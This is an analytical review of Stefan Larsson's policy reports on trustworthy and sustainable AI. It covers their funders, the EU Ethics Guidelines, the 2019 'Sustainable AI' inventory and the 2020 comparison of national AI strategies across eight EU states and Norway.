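# Stefan Larsson's policy reports on trustworthy and sustainable AI in Sweden and the EU

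## Who Larsson is, who commissioned the reports, and what the EU means by trustworthy AI

Stefan Larsson is a Swedish lawyer and socio-legal researcher at Lund University who has written and edited reports on artificial intelligence (AI) for policymakers since the late 2010s. He has a law degree and two doctorates, one in sociology of law (the study of how law works in society) and one in spatial planning. He is an associate professor in technology and social change and leads a research group on AI and society. According to his author page in the journal Internet Policy Review, the group studies AI on consumer markets, in the public sector, in health and in social robotics. Much of its work concerns trust and transparency, meaning whether people can see what an automated system does with their data and who is responsible for the result.

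His reports fall into two periods. The early ones, written before the EU had a law specifically on AI, deal with ethics, trust and national governments' plans. *Developing Platform Economies*, edited by Larsson and Andersson Schwarz (2018), is a forerunner to the series and covers digital platforms. The two best-known reports came next. *Sustainable AI*, by Larsson, Anneroth and colleagues (2019), is an inventory of ethical, social and legal problems, and *Human-Centred AI in the EU*, edited by Larsson, Ingram Bogusz and Andersson Schwarz (2020), compares national AI strategies. From 2023 Larsson turned to the EU's new AI law and whether it can keep pace with the technology. Lund University lists three such texts for policymakers, including one on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The readers in the last column are partly inferred from who published each report.

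| Date | Report | Co-authors or co-editors | Commissioner or publisher | Likely readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | *Developing Platform Economies* | Jonas Andersson Schwarz | European Liberal Forum, with Fores | EU policymakers |
| April 2019 | *Sustainable AI* | Mikael Anneroth, Anna Felländer, Li Felländer-Tsai, Fredrik Heintz, Rebecka Cedering Ångström | AI Sustainability Center, with a grant from Vinnova | Regulators, researchers, companies |
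| 2020 | *Human-Centred AI in the EU* | Claire Ingram Bogusz, Jonas Andersson Schwarz | European Liberal Forum, with Fores | EU and national policymakers |
| November 2023 | *Reglering av AI* ("Regulating AI") | None | Growth Analysis, a Swedish state agency | Swedish government |
| October 2025 | *Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI* | A. Bellogín, P. Giudici, J. Pang, G. Schimpf, B. Sengupta, G. Solmaz | Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | European policymakers |
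| November 2025 | *Flexibly unpredictable?* (book chapter) | None | Foundation for European Progressive Studies | Policymakers, mainly on the centre-left |

The AI Sustainability Center also published a shorter companion to the 2019 inventory, *The Socio-Legal Relevance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which Larsson wrote alone. Lund University files one more text as a report, a 17-page manuscript from January 2024 that Larsson wrote with J. Hildén and K. Söderlund on the same AI law. The manuscript is a draft of an academic article that a law journal published in March 2026.

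### The forerunner on platforms

In the 2018 volume, a digital platform is a service such as Amazon or Airbnb that brings together separate groups (for example, hosts and travellers) and uses data and automation to match them. The book grew out of a one-day workshop in Stockholm on 8 October 2018, which Fores (2018) announced as part of a project with funding from the European Liberal Forum.

It has four chapters. Joakim Wernberg, an economic geographer, explained the economics of multi-sided markets and argued that a lack of trust can limit a platform more than a lack of data. Andersson Schwarz, a media researcher, compared regulation in the EU and the United States. Kristóf Gyódi of the University of Warsaw compared a large set of Airbnb listings in London, Paris, Los Angeles and New York. He found that the stricter rules in Paris and New York had done more to limit professional operators,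 while the market in Los Angeles, which had no effective framework, had become more commercial. The comparison supports a link between rules and outcomes but doesn't prove it, because it covers only four cities and they differ in more than their rules. In the last chapter, the two editors described what happens to a society when a few companies own the platforms that others depend on.

AI is a minor topic in the book, but parts of the later agenda are already present. Larsson and Andersson Schwarz wrote in the introduction that policymakers would have to secure fairness, accountability and transparency in automated systems. They also concluded from Gyódi's study that regulators need evidence of what people do in a market before writing rules for it. The 2020 volume has the same publisher, two of the same editors and much the same format, with invited authors each writing a chapter.

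### Who paid for the two main reports

Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, funded *Sustainable AI*. Vinnova is a state authority under the Ministry of Climate and Enterprise, and says in *Our mission* that it invests about SEK 3.5 billion a year in research and innovation. The grant behind the report was small by comparison, at SEK 480,000 for a project that ran from April 2018 to January 2019, according to Vinnova's project page *AI Ethics and Sustainability*. It went to Anna Felländer's own company. Felländer led the project and co-wrote the report. In 2018, she and Elaine Weidman Grunewald founded the AI Sustainability Center, which published the report.

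The Center brought companies, public bodies and researchers together to test ways of managing the risks of AI. Its members included Google Sweden, the telecoms company Telia, the municipalities of Stockholm and Malmö and several universities, according to the page *AI Sustainability Center (AISC)* from KTH, a technical university in Stockholm. The Center used "sustainable AI" to mean an approach that gives the effects of AI on people and society as much weight as commercial gain. The 2019 report, which is not about the environment, uses the term in the same sense, for AI whose ethical, social and legal effects people manage so that its benefits can last.

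The Center's stated goals included a standard or certificate for the ethical management of AI. According to Vinnova's *Framework for Sustainable AI*, a second and much larger Vinnova project began a month after the inventory came out, with SEK 10 million for the Center to develop and test a risk framework with its partners. In 2021 the Center moved from research and consulting to a risk-assessment product for businesses and renamed itself anch.AI, according to AI Magazine's *anch.AI*. A Canadian firm later bought it. The publisher of a report that urged more attention to AI ethics therefore went on to sell help with AI ethics, which is a reason to check the report's claims of unmet need against its evidence. This does not make the findings wrong, and five of the six authors came from universities, a medical school or the telecoms company Ericsson.

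The two edited volumes came indirectly from party politics, through Fores and the European Liberal Forum. Fores, short for Forum for reforms, entrepreneurship and sustainability, is a Swedish think tank that calls itself green, liberal and independent. It works on climate policy, migration, entrepreneurship and digital policy. Larsson headed its Digital Society Program in 2018, and Robin Vetter held that post by the time of the 2020 volume. The European Liberal Forum is the official political foundation of the ALDE Party, the liberal party at European level. It dates from 2007 and had 47 member organisations in 2020.

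The Forum published both volumes with support from Fores, and the European Parliament contributed funds (the 2018 imprint has "co-founded", evidently a misprint for "co-funded"). In the 2020 volume, Larsson and colleagues thank the Forum for its financial support. According to the imprint, the views are the authors' alone and do not necessarily reflect those of the Parliament or the Forum, and neither body is responsible for the content. This disclaimer does not cover Fores, and it does not settle whether a funder influenced the choice of topic. In the 2018 volume, Andersson Schwarz criticised regulators, particularly American ones, for struggling with harms that do not show up in consumer prices, so that volume, at least, did not argue for leaving companies alone.

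Larsson's later publishers are more varied. Growth Analysis evaluates Swedish growth policy for the government, and the ACM is an international society of computing professionals. The Foundation for European Progressive Studies is the social democratic counterpart of the European Liberal Forum, so Larsson has written for the foundations of two competing political families.

### The Ethics Guidelines, step by step

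Both main reports rely on vocabulary from the EU. In April 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published an AI strategy with three aims: to raise investment, to prepare people for social and economic change, and to ensure "an appropriate ethical and legal framework". In June 2018 it set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI to help with this. Larsson (2020) notes in *AI i EU* ("AI in the EU") that the group had 52 members, who came from universities, industry and non-governmental organisations. One member, Fredrik Heintz, a computer scientist at Linköping University, co-wrote the 2019 report with Larsson and contributed a commentary to the 2020 volume. He therefore helped develop the standard the 2020 report uses to assess national governments.

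The group released a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented its "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI" on 8 April 2019. Lund's library dates the inventory by Larsson and colleagues to the next day, so they could mention the final text but had little time to build on it.

"Human-centred AI" is the broad policy idea that AI serves people and stays under their control. In his commentary, Heintz calls AI "a means to improve life for us, not an end in itself". "Trustworthy AI" is a narrower term, which the group defined in steps from the abstract to the practical.

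The group began by defining trustworthy AI as *lawful*, meaning that it respects the laws that apply to it; *ethical*, meaning that it respects ethical principles and values; and *robust*, both technically and in the social setting where people use it. A system needs all three, since a legal tool can still be manipulative and a well-meant one can still be unreliable. Larsson points out that the group expressly declined to deal with legal questions, yet centred its text on accountability, transparency and data protection, which all have a large legal side.

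Under the ethical component come four principles:

- **Respect for human autonomy:** people who deal with an AI system keep the power to decide for themselves.
- **Prevention of harm:** the system does not injure people or make their situation worse.
- **Fairness:** benefits and burdens fall justly, without discrimination.
- **Explicability:** people can find out what the system does and why it reached a given result.

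These can conflict. A developer who wants to check a system for ethnic bias needs to know the ethnicity of the people in the data, but privacy is a reason not to collect that information. The group acknowledged such tensions, as the law blog Inside Privacy noted in *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

The third step turns the principles into seven requirements for systems in use. The European Commission's summary, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), explains each requirement in general terms. Hiring software provides a concrete example. In the 2019 inventory, Larsson and colleagues cite a tool under development at Amazon that had learned to rank male applicants above female ones. If another developer now built software to read applications and rank the candidates for an employer, the requirements would mean roughly the following.

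1. **Human agency and oversight.** A recruiter can understand the ranking, overrule it and switch the tool off.
2. **Technical robustness and safety.** The same application gets the same score each time, outsiders cannot tamper with the system, and the employer has a fallback if it fails.
3. **Privacy and data governance.** The developer has a legitimate right to the applicants' data and checks its quality. Records of past hiring that consist mostly of men are a warning sign.
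4. **Transparency.** Candidates know that software is assessing them, and they can get an explanation in words they understand.
5. **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.** The developer tests whether women or older applicants score lower without good reason, and makes sure that people with disabilities can use the application form.
6. **Societal and environmental well-being.** The developer considers wider effects, such as what happens to people whom the tool ranks low if every large employer buys it, and how much energy it consumes.
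7. **Accountability.** Someone answers for the results, an auditor can examine the data and the design, and a rejected candidate has a way to seek redress.

Some of these requirements are easier to check than others. A developer can measure a gap between men's and women's scores in an afternoon, though the requirement doesn't specify how large a gap is unfair. Nobody has a comparable measure of societal well-being. The group also expected developers to repeat the checks throughout a system's life, since a tool that passes at first may fail after new data or a new version.

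The last step is a checklist. The 2019 text included a trial version, which companies and other organisations tested until 1 December that year. More than 350 took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). The group presented the revised list on 17 July 2020 as a document and a prototype web tool, with questions under each of the seven requirements. Developers and organisations that use AI answer the questions themselves. They may add or ignore items, and there was no certification scheme for the list when it appeared, as Inside Privacy noted in *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020).

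### Guidelines and law

The Ethics Guidelines are not legally binding, unlike a law, which authorities can enforce and courts can apply. A developer who ignores them breaks no law by doing so, and a rejected job applicant cannot sue an employer for failing to follow them.

Several of the seven requirements cover ground where binding law already existed. In the 2020 volume, Larsson and colleagues make this point about privacy and non-discrimination. An employer whose software rejects women because of their sex breaks anti-discrimination law, whether or not the employer follows the Guidelines, and one who misuses applicants' data breaks the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law. The Guidelines add most where those laws don't apply or are hard to apply, such as oversight by a recruiter or effects across the whole labour market. In 2019, a developer could decline to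 follow the Guidelines in those areas without legal consequence.

That changed in part when the EU moved from advice to legislation. Larsson and Ledendal (2022) followed this shift in *AI i offentlig sektor* ("AI in the public sector"), with a focus on Swedish public administration. The AI Act, a binding regulation that the EU adopted in 2024, imposes duties on those who develop or use AI systems according to the risk involved.

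## The 2019 report "Sustainable AI": an inventory of ethical, social and legal problems

Larsson and his five co-authors found that knowledge about the effects of AI on society was scattered across many disciplines, and that much of it appeared outside academic journals, in reports and white papers from companies, expert groups and government agencies. They therefore took a broad approach. They reviewed reports and articles on four problem areas, ran a bibliometric analysis (a statistical study of publications through their citations and vocabulary), and looked more closely at medicine, telecommunications and digital platforms.

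"Sustainable AI" gives no search method for its review and describes the review's four headings as far from exhaustive. The review shows which problems people had documented by 2019, but not how common those problems were.

### Four problem areas

**Bias** here means that a system treats some groups worse than others, usually without anyone intending it. One example is COMPAS, software that American public bodies used to predict whether an offender would commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, and wrongly rated white defendants as low-risk more often than black ones. Larsson and colleagues saw two sources of such results: data that reflect an unequal society, and the values of the people who design and use the system. They also described an attempted remedy by Pymetrics, a New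 York company that had job applicants play games testing memory and attention, then recommended those who resembled an employer's best staff. Larsson and colleagues only hinted at the weakness of this method, which is that past discrimination may have shaped who the best staff are.

Under **accountability**, "Sustainable AI" gives the example of a woman killed in Arizona in March 2018 by a car that Uber was using in self-driving trials. Investigators in such a case have to weigh the software, the safety driver, the vehicle and outside events. The report argues that accidents like this would damage public trust even if self-driving cars proved much safer than human drivers overall.

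Under **malicious use**, "Sustainable AI" mentioned autonomous weapons but gave more space to less dramatic threats, such as automated accounts that spread political messages. It cited a study of one such network from the time of the 2016 Brexit referendum.

On **transparency**, "Sustainable AI" cited a legal dispute, still open in 2019, over whether the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to an explanation of an automated decision.

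The areas overlap. Researchers can test a website for bias by creating fake user profiles that differ only in gender, for example, and comparing what each one gets. According to the inventory, American computer-crime law allowed companies to block such tests, which keeps any bias hidden and means nobody has to answer for it. All of these examples predate the public's first encounter with chatbots built on large language models.

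### Seven challenges to transparency

The most detailed part of the review is a list of seven challenges to transparency, which Larsson had developed in earlier work in Swedish. The list can be applied to one of the inventory's medical examples, a chatbot for triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care). The chatbot asks about symptoms, follows a decision tree, and advises the patient on what to do. Some insurance companies sent customers to it first because it was cheaper than a doctor. The right-hand column is an illustration, not a record of any particular product.

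| Challenge | What it means | In the case of the triage chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary software | A company keeps its code and data secret to protect its position in the market | The developer refuses to publish the rules that separate urgent cases from minor ones |
| Gaming | People who know the rules can exploit them | Patients learn which answers lead to a quick appointment |
| Literacy | It takes skill to understand an algorithm and its consequences | A patient can read the rules but can't judge whether they are medically sound |
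| Metaphors and terms | The words in an explanation affect what people believe and accept | The name "digital doctor" suggests a clinician's judgement |
| Market complexity | Data pass through many companies | Details of symptoms travel from the app to an insurer and on to other firms |
| Personalised outcomes | Each user gets a different result | No single patient can notice that women with chest pain receive weaker advice than men |
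| Algorithmic complexity | People can see that a self-learning system solves a problem, but not how | Nobody can explain why the system told one patient to stay at home |

Larsson and colleagues classed proprietary software and gaming as conflicts of interest. In both, someone could disclose the information but has a reason not to. The developer would lose a trade secret, and the clinic could no longer give appointments to those who need them most. Society has to decide whether openness is worth that loss. The other five are problems of knowledge, because they would remain even if the developer published everything. A patient with the chatbot's complete code would still not understand it or know what the chatbot had told other people.

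Conflicts of interest and problems of knowledge need different policy remedies. A legislator can resolve many conflicts of interest by requiring the developer to give a regulator confidential access to the system. This protects the trade secret and keeps patients from learning details they could exploit. Problems of knowledge call for plainer explanations, training, or outside experts who test the system on many simulated users. The inventory gives some weight to this last option, under the name "auditability".

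The two groups partly overlap. "Sustainable AI" attributed market complexity partly to proprietary arrangements, so companies that trade in data may also have an interest in obscurity. Not every challenge applies to every system. Algorithmic complexity would hardly matter in a simple decision tree that a doctor could check branch by branch, but it would matter a great deal in a triage service built on a large language model.

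### The bibliometric study

In November 2018 the authors and Fredrik Åström, a bibliometrician at Lund University, searched Web of Science, a database that mainly indexes international journals. They looked for publications that combined AI with ethics, both broadly defined. Each publication had to have at least one term from each of two lists in its title, abstract or keywords.

- **Technical terms (13):** these included "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "robotics", "big data", "data mining" and "pattern recognition".
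- **Ethical and legal terms (9):** any word beginning with "ethic", "moral" or "legal", plus "normative", "accountability", "social norm", "machine bias", "social bias" and "algorithmic governance".

The search found 2,706 publications, three quarters of them from after 2011. To see which fields these drew on, Larsson and his co-authors counted how often each pair of journals was cited in the same publication, since journals that are often cited together probably belong to the same field. The 731 journals with at least ten citations formed five clusters: law, psychology, computer science, medicine and the social sciences. The general journals Science and Nature were in the middle.

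A similar analysis of vocabulary started from 40,349 terms and kept 306 that were relevant and appeared at least 20 times. These terms formed three clusters. One linked robots and autonomous systems to ethics and morality, another contained the technical language of machine learning, and the third linked privacy and consent to medical research. Larsson and colleagues concluded that the field had grown fast, and that "accountability" and "social bias" appeared less often than "ethics".

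The choice of search terms weakens that last result. "Ethics" is a broad word that an abstract may mention in passing, while "social bias" is a narrow phrase with many synonyms. Computer scientists who study the same problem often write about "fairness" or "discrimination", but the search included neither word. It also left out "transparency", which is one of the report's four problem areas. The sample would have missed any article on fair algorithms that used none of the nine ethical and legal terms.

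The technical list, by contrast, was too broad. "Big data" and "robotics" brought in work that has little to do with AI as the rest of the report discusses it, such as an article on the legal status of a hospital database. An appendix describes a much narrower search, for "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" together with "ethic" or "accountability", which left 46 articles after a co-citation analysis. Because of that extra step, the two totals are not strictly comparable, but they suggest how much the result depends on the search terms.

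The search also covered only one database, Web of Science, which leaves out most of the reports and white papers that "Sustainable AI" says the field relied on. The sample was mainly in English, and the report acknowledges that it could not show whether Swedish or Nordic legal research was developing in the same way as American research. The growth curve has no baseline, and AI research as a whole was expanding in those years, so the share that dealt with ethics may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

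The study shows that by 2018 several disciplines, notably medicine, were publishing a growing number of articles on AI and ethics. But even a perfect count of terms would not measure knowledge, because a hundred articles can mention accountability without settling who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone.

### Medicine, telecommunications and platforms

The medical study is the most concrete of the three sector studies. Besides the chatbot, it describes two products. The first is a contraceptive app that estimates a woman's risk of pregnancy from the body temperatures she records. After hundreds of complaints about unwanted pregnancies, the Swedish Medical Products Agency reviewed the app, and it closed the case in 2018 after the company made the risk clearer in the user instructions. Larsson and colleagues noted that this also made the user's responsibility clearer, and asked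 what happens to a user who cannot understand the instructions. In terms of the seven challenges, the agency treated transparency as a matter of disclosure, although part of the problem was literacy.

The other product estimates how long a cancer patient with bone metastases has left to live, so that doctors neither overtreat nor undertreat. Because its developers had validated it on several populations, "Sustainable AI" focuses less on its accuracy than on the conversation in which a doctor has to justify a treatment to the patient and relatives and the estimate conflicts with the patient's chance of survival.

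They also found that nobody had settled whether the designer of a health care algorithm or the doctor who relied on it should be responsible for a mistake. Privacy also conflicted with innovation, because developers need large amounts of patient data, and some patients gave their data for another purpose and can no longer be asked for consent.

The telecommunications study is less detailed. Operators use AI to monitor their networks, predict traffic and repair faults, if possible without human help. Because hospitals, transport systems and public authorities run their own AI tools over these networks, responsibility for a failure may be spread among several organisations, though the study gives no example of this.

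Digital platforms raise a different question, namely whose values an automated system should apply. A platform that removes offensive posts in many countries has to choose between conflicting laws and customs. "Sustainable AI" also raises the questions of whether a platform should passively reproduce its users' biases or counteract them, and who should decide, but leaves both open.

### The three recommendations

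At the front of the inventory are three recommendations:

1. **Regulation.** Governments need to give more focused attention to ethical frameworks and to how existing law applies to AI. Regulators need encouragement and training to keep up with the technology.
2. **Research across disciplines.** Engineers, social scientists, doctors and scholars in the humanities should study applied AI together, in cooperation with companies and the public sector.
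3. **Trust.** Researchers should find out more about social bias, and about how transparency and accountability affect people's trust in AI and their acceptance of it.

The cases support all three recommendations in a general way. For instance, the contraceptive app and the grey area in health care both show regulators and doctors working with unclear rules. But the recommendations don't specify a law to change, a budget or a deadline, so it would be hard to tell later whether anyone had carried them out.

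The report's evidence also does not establish its main claim, that researchers and developers had not sufficiently considered or tested the ethical, social and legal aspects of AI. The introduction already presents this claim as the problem the project was set up to address. The inventory illustrates it with well-chosen cases, but testing it would have required something like a sample of AI projects and a count of those that had checked for bias before launch.

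### The word "sustainable"

*Sustainable AI* does not deal with electricity or carbon emissions, though readers today will probably expect it to from the title. The search terms included nothing about the environment, and the telecommunications study describes networks with 5.7 billion subscribers without mentioning the power they use.

The title can now mislead, because the meaning of "sustainable AI" has since narrowed. In a 2021 paper also called *Sustainable AI*, Aimee van Wynsberghe defined the term as a movement to change the whole life cycle of AI products "towards greater ecological integrity and social justice", but many later writers kept only the ecological half. According to *Bridging the Gap* (2025), "sustainability" in discussions of AI most often means environmental sustainability alone, and the *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) uses the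 word in that sense. The current debate distinguishes "AI for sustainability", such as the use of AI against climate change, from the "sustainability of AI", which concerns the technology's own footprint. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) adds a third environmental category, the harm that AI applications do to the environment, intended or not.

In the report's defence, the environment is only one of the three traditional pillars of sustainability, beside society and the economy. In Hyperight's *Leading the Human-Centric Shift*, Felländer describes the ethical risks of AI in economic terms, as a "negative externality", a cost that a company imposes on others without paying for it. She also calls them a form of "AI pollution". If discrimination is a kind of pollution, "sustainable" is a reasonable name for AI that avoids it.

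Later work also uses "sustainable AI" in the social sense. *A Survey on AI Sustainability* (2022) divides the subject into environmental and social halves, and its review of earlier work includes an approach based on ethical, social and legal challenges that is evidently the Swedish one. In *Artificial Intelligence, Power and Sustainability*, Hasselbalch and van Wynsberghe (2025) list discrimination and surveillance alongside carbon emissions as ways AI is unsustainable. They treat the word as a reason to ask which AI practices people want to maintain and which they want to repair.

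This justifies the choice of word better than it justifies the omission. On the three-pillar view, an inventory of sustainable AI should also cover the environment. The omission is partly excused because most writing on AI's environmental footprint came after 2019. But the Ethics Guidelines published the same week already included environmental well-being, and Heintz worked on both texts. By 2024 he was listing higher energy consumption among the risks of AI, according to a talk summary in Silow's *AI and sustainability 2024*.

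### The authors' interests and the fate of the Center

Two of the six authors worked at Ericsson. Felländer's Center, which planned to introduce a certificate, stood to benefit if readers concluded that AI was badly governed.

The report was open about this. The title page lists the affiliations, and the introduction says that the project should help organisations meet certain standards "and eventually receive certification". None of the three recommendations mentions certification. Most of the cases came from outside researchers, journalists and public agencies with no stake in the Center, and anyone can check them. This is a good answer for the individual cases. It is less convincing for the general claim of unmet need, which the report did not measure, and for the telecommunications study, which is the closest to Ericsson's business and the only one without a controversial example.

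The project also combined research with product development. In January 2019, three months before the report came out, the project team had already told Vinnova that it had built a framework for organisations, based on four "pitfalls": misuse of data, the bias of the creator, immature AI and biased data. Larsson's and Heintz's ties to the Center later grew closer, and *Achieving a Data-driven Risk Assessment Methodology for Ethical AI* (Felländer, Rebane and colleagues, 2021) lists it as an affiliation for both, alongside their universities.

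That paper describes a later version of the framework, in which an organisation defines the AI system it wants to assess, and staff in different roles answer a survey of more than 150 questions with "yes", "in progress", "not sure" or "no". They then identify what could go wrong, agree on countermeasures, consult the people affected, and repeat the survey.

Felländer and colleagues tried the method on two systems. One used 64 pieces of information about job seekers to predict how far each was from finding work, and there were early concerns that it might discriminate against groups such as foreign-born women. The assessment found nine scenarios that were likely and potentially severe. In response, the organisation changed the case workers' screen, added explanations of the results and set up a permanent ethics group. The other system, still at the planning stage, was meant to detect tax fraud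 on online marketplaces. A year after the assessment, the organisation had an ethics policy and a plan for a steering committee.

These changes are procedural, and the paper gives no figures on whether the first system became fairer to foreign-born women. The method's designers also evaluated it, and they warned that a self-assessment survey can wrongly confirm its own effectiveness.

Vinnova's second grant ended in May 2021. In their final account to Vinnova, the project members said they had tested the framework on about 70 per cent of their partners and had helped develop standards. They did not mention a certification scheme. The Center, renamed anch.AI, then raised $2.1 million from investors, according to MarTech Series' *anch.AI, former AI Sustainability Center, Secures $2.1M in Seed Funding*. In March 2022 it launched a software platform for screening, auditing and reporting on AI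 systems. It had about 20 clients at the time, including the Swedish Tax Agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anch.AI launches free Ethical Governance Platform* (2022).

The sales pitch came to rely more on law. In her slides *Innovation humans can trust* (2024), Felländer promises compliance teams that they will avoid fines of up to 7 per cent of revenue under the AI Act. The Canadian company Fairly AI later bought anch.AI and renamed the combined business Asenion, according to Benhamou Global Ventures' *Fairly AI acquires Anch.AI to launch Asenion*. The announcement is undated but probably from about 2025, since it puts the start of the research, in 2016, nine years earlier. Felländer is a co-founder of Asenion. Since May 2026 she has also led the European branch of the Ethical AI Governance Group, a network of investors, executives and entrepreneurs (EAIGG, 2026).

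There is no public sign that the Center or its successors ever issued a certificate. The nearest equivalent is anch.AI's description of itself, in its AI4Europe profile, as an "independent validator" of ethical AI. A certificate normally depends on a published standard and on a certifier that did not help build or improve what it certifies. But anch.AI both recommended ways for its clients to reduce their risks and audited the result.

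## The 2020 volume "Human-Centred AI in the EU": did national strategies follow the Ethics Guidelines?

The Ethics Guidelines were only advice, so their effect depended partly on whether national governments took them up. Larsson and colleagues looked for their influence in the national AI strategies of eight member states (Portugal, Poland, the Netherlands, Italy, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland and Sweden) and of Norway. In its Coordinated Plan of December 2018, the European Commission had encouraged every member state to set out its aims and measures for AI in a national strategy by mid-2019. Norway is not a member, but it belongs to the EU's single market and the plan covered it too.

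The three editors wrote the opening chapter, and seven invited analysts wrote one chapter each. They relied mainly on published documents and occasional interviews, and had no common scoring scheme. Frans af Malmborg counted references to EU bodies and concepts and interviewed Norwegian officials. Katja de Vries asked who had written the Dutch documents, why there were several, and how people had reacted. Pedro Rubim Borges Fortes, who wrote on Portugal, acknowledged that an in-depth study would have required fieldwork and many interviews. The chapters are therefore more useful for learning how each government wrote about trust than for ranking the governments. The sample also leaves out France and Germany, the EU's two largest economies.

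Larsson and colleagues concluded that the Guidelines had a substantial impact on later strategies. The expert group's second document, a list of 33 Policy and Investment Recommendations from 26 June 2019, seemed to have less impact. Among other things, it called for civil society organisations to test AI systems independently, for limits on commercial surveillance, and for public bodies to use their purchasing power to promote trustworthy AI. Timing is part of the explanation, since the Czech and Portuguese strategies were already out. Length probably mattered too. A ministry can copy the Guidelines' seven requirements onto one page, but many of the 33 recommendations would have cost money or required a change of policy.

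| Country | Date of strategy | Main emphasis | Place of trustworthy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 18 December 2017 | Leading in the application of AI | Trust discussed at length |
| Sweden | 16 May 2018 | Leading in the use of digital technology | A few general statements |
| Denmark | 14 March 2019 | Research and practical uses of AI | A promise of trustworthy AI and algorithms |
| Czech Republic | 6 May 2019 | Growth and competitiveness | Mostly indirect |
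| Portugal | 11 June 2019 | Digital skills and innovation | Principles adopted, requirements less so |
| Italy | 31 July 2019 (draft), July 2020 | Infrastructure, skills and industry | Civic values and human rights |
| Poland | 21 August 2019 (draft), September 2020 (second draft) | Skills, research and support for companies | A main pillar |
| Netherlands | October 2019 | Economic and social opportunities | Few references, separate Dutch guidelines |
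| Norway | 14 January 2020 | Innovation, skills and research | A chapter of its own |

### Norway, Portugal and Poland

Norway followed the EU most closely of the Nordic countries, despite not being a member. Its 67-page strategy uses the expert group's definition of AI, adopts all seven requirements and has a chapter on trustworthy AI. Af Malmborg found the word "trustworthy" 25 times in it, but only four times in all the other Nordic policy documents he examined combined. He acknowledged that this was partly because most of the other documents were older than the EU texts.

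One Norwegian official told af Malmborg that the Coordinated Plan was "a kind of order" to governments to cover certain areas. An interviewee also described the search for figures on AI investment, which the European Commission wanted to show to the world, as "creative accounting". Both remarks are reasons for caution, since a government can write what the EU wants to read without changing what it does. Af Malmborg raised this possibility himself, which organisation theory calls "decoupling", and left open whether Norway would carry out its plans.

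Portugal's strategy grew out of an older digital skills programme. The research section of a 2017 report from that programme included no ethical concerns. But in the 2019 strategy, the government called ethics one of the hardest challenges in research and wanted developers to select data carefully to avoid bias. The minister responsible for science wrote in the foreword that AI should be "ethical-by-design".

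The Portuguese strategy borrowed less from the Guidelines where they were more concrete. Fortes found the four ethical principles in it, but only general references to transparency, whereas the expert group had asked for traceable decisions, explanations suited to the listener, and a right for people to know when they are dealing with a machine. The strategy also described systems that make decisions on their own but did not clearly require human oversight of them. It contained little on regulation or consumer protection and no details of funding.

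Poland is the most surprising of the three because its conservative government openly opposed liberal democracy, yet Larsson and colleagues found little trace of this in its AI documents. They attributed the documents' measured tone to civil servants. Work on the strategy began in 2018, when the Ministry of Digitisation invited more than 180 experts to contribute. A large part of their 250-page paper of November 2018 covered ethics, with human dignity as the foundation. The first draft of the strategy, in August 2019, included translated material from the Guidelines, and the shorter second draft listed the seven requirements in an annex. Kasia Söderlund, who wrote the chapter, concluded that Polish policymakers had taken ethics seriously throughout.

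She relies on plans because Poland had not adopted a final strategy when the volume went to press. The second draft listed 20 funding programmes worth about €2 billion, but these were for innovation in general. One ministry complained that the draft had no schedule and named nobody to carry out the measures. The government replied that a detailed action plan would follow.

### The Netherlands, Italy and the Czech Republic

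The Dutch strategy consists of three letters to parliament from three ministries, one with a 64-page action plan attached. De Vries saw this as a source of fragmentation. She also suspected that the government had kept difficult questions about rights out of the glossy action plan. The plan refers to the Guidelines but leaves the market to decide how to apply them. The letter on public values and human rights never uses the word "trust". The letter on data analysis by public bodies mentions the Guidelines only in footnotes and proposes its own safeguards in eight areas, such as explainability, auditability and regular testing.

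This could be a strength. Dutch ministers thought the European concepts were too abstract to affect how anyone develops AI, and the eight safeguards are in some respects more specific than the seven requirements. For example, under the safeguards a public body should in principle avoid algorithms that are too complex to explain, and it remains responsible for decisions made with software it has bought.

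The Netherlands had good reason to want such rules. In one scandal, the tax office used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, and it allegedly flagged families partly for having a second nationality. Thousands of families, perhaps as many as 20,000, were potential victims, and some had to pay the tax office tens of thousands of euros. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI, a system for detecting benefit and tax fraud, violated the right to private life because it was not transparent and verifiable enough. Neither case appears in the letter on data analysis, though both were under way when the ministry wrote it.

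De Vries was also sceptical about the funding. The government planned to spend at a base level of €45 million a year on AI from 2019 to 2025, with much of it coming from existing innovation budgets. The employers' confederation had proposed €2 billion over seven years, with about half coming from companies.

The Italian and Czech strategies both emphasised economic development. Larsson and colleagues describe the Italian strategy as combining respect for civic values with plans for digital infrastructure and help for small companies. Francesco Cappelletti doubted that Italy's slow political system could carry out the plans. The Ministry of Industry and Trade coordinated the Czech strategy, and Anas Zaza found that even its education and regulation measures served mainly economic aims.

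### The Nordic countries

In the chapter comparing Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, Cory Robinson looked for openness, transparency and trust, three values he considered typical of the region. He searched each strategy for the relevant words and then read the surrounding passages. Words beginning with "trust" appeared 41 times in the Finnish document, 40 in the Norwegian, six in the Danish and two in the Swedish. Transparency was present in all four, but "openness" appeared only once each in the Danish and Finnish texts and not at all in the others.

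The result for openness is less striking than it looks, because Robinson apparently searched only for the full word "openness", which would miss phrases such as "open data". The searches for trust and transparency included parts of words. The totals also depend on the length of each strategy. Sweden's refers to transparency only three times, but it has just 12 pages, so the references are slightly more frequent per page than Norway's 14.

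The Finnish authors argued that people use mobile networks without understanding them, so trust may matter more than transparency. Robinson objected that dismissing people's concerns like this could reduce trust. He judged Sweden's strategy the weakest of the four and an example of "what not to do", because it named risks such as discrimination and disinformation without explaining how public bodies would deal with them.

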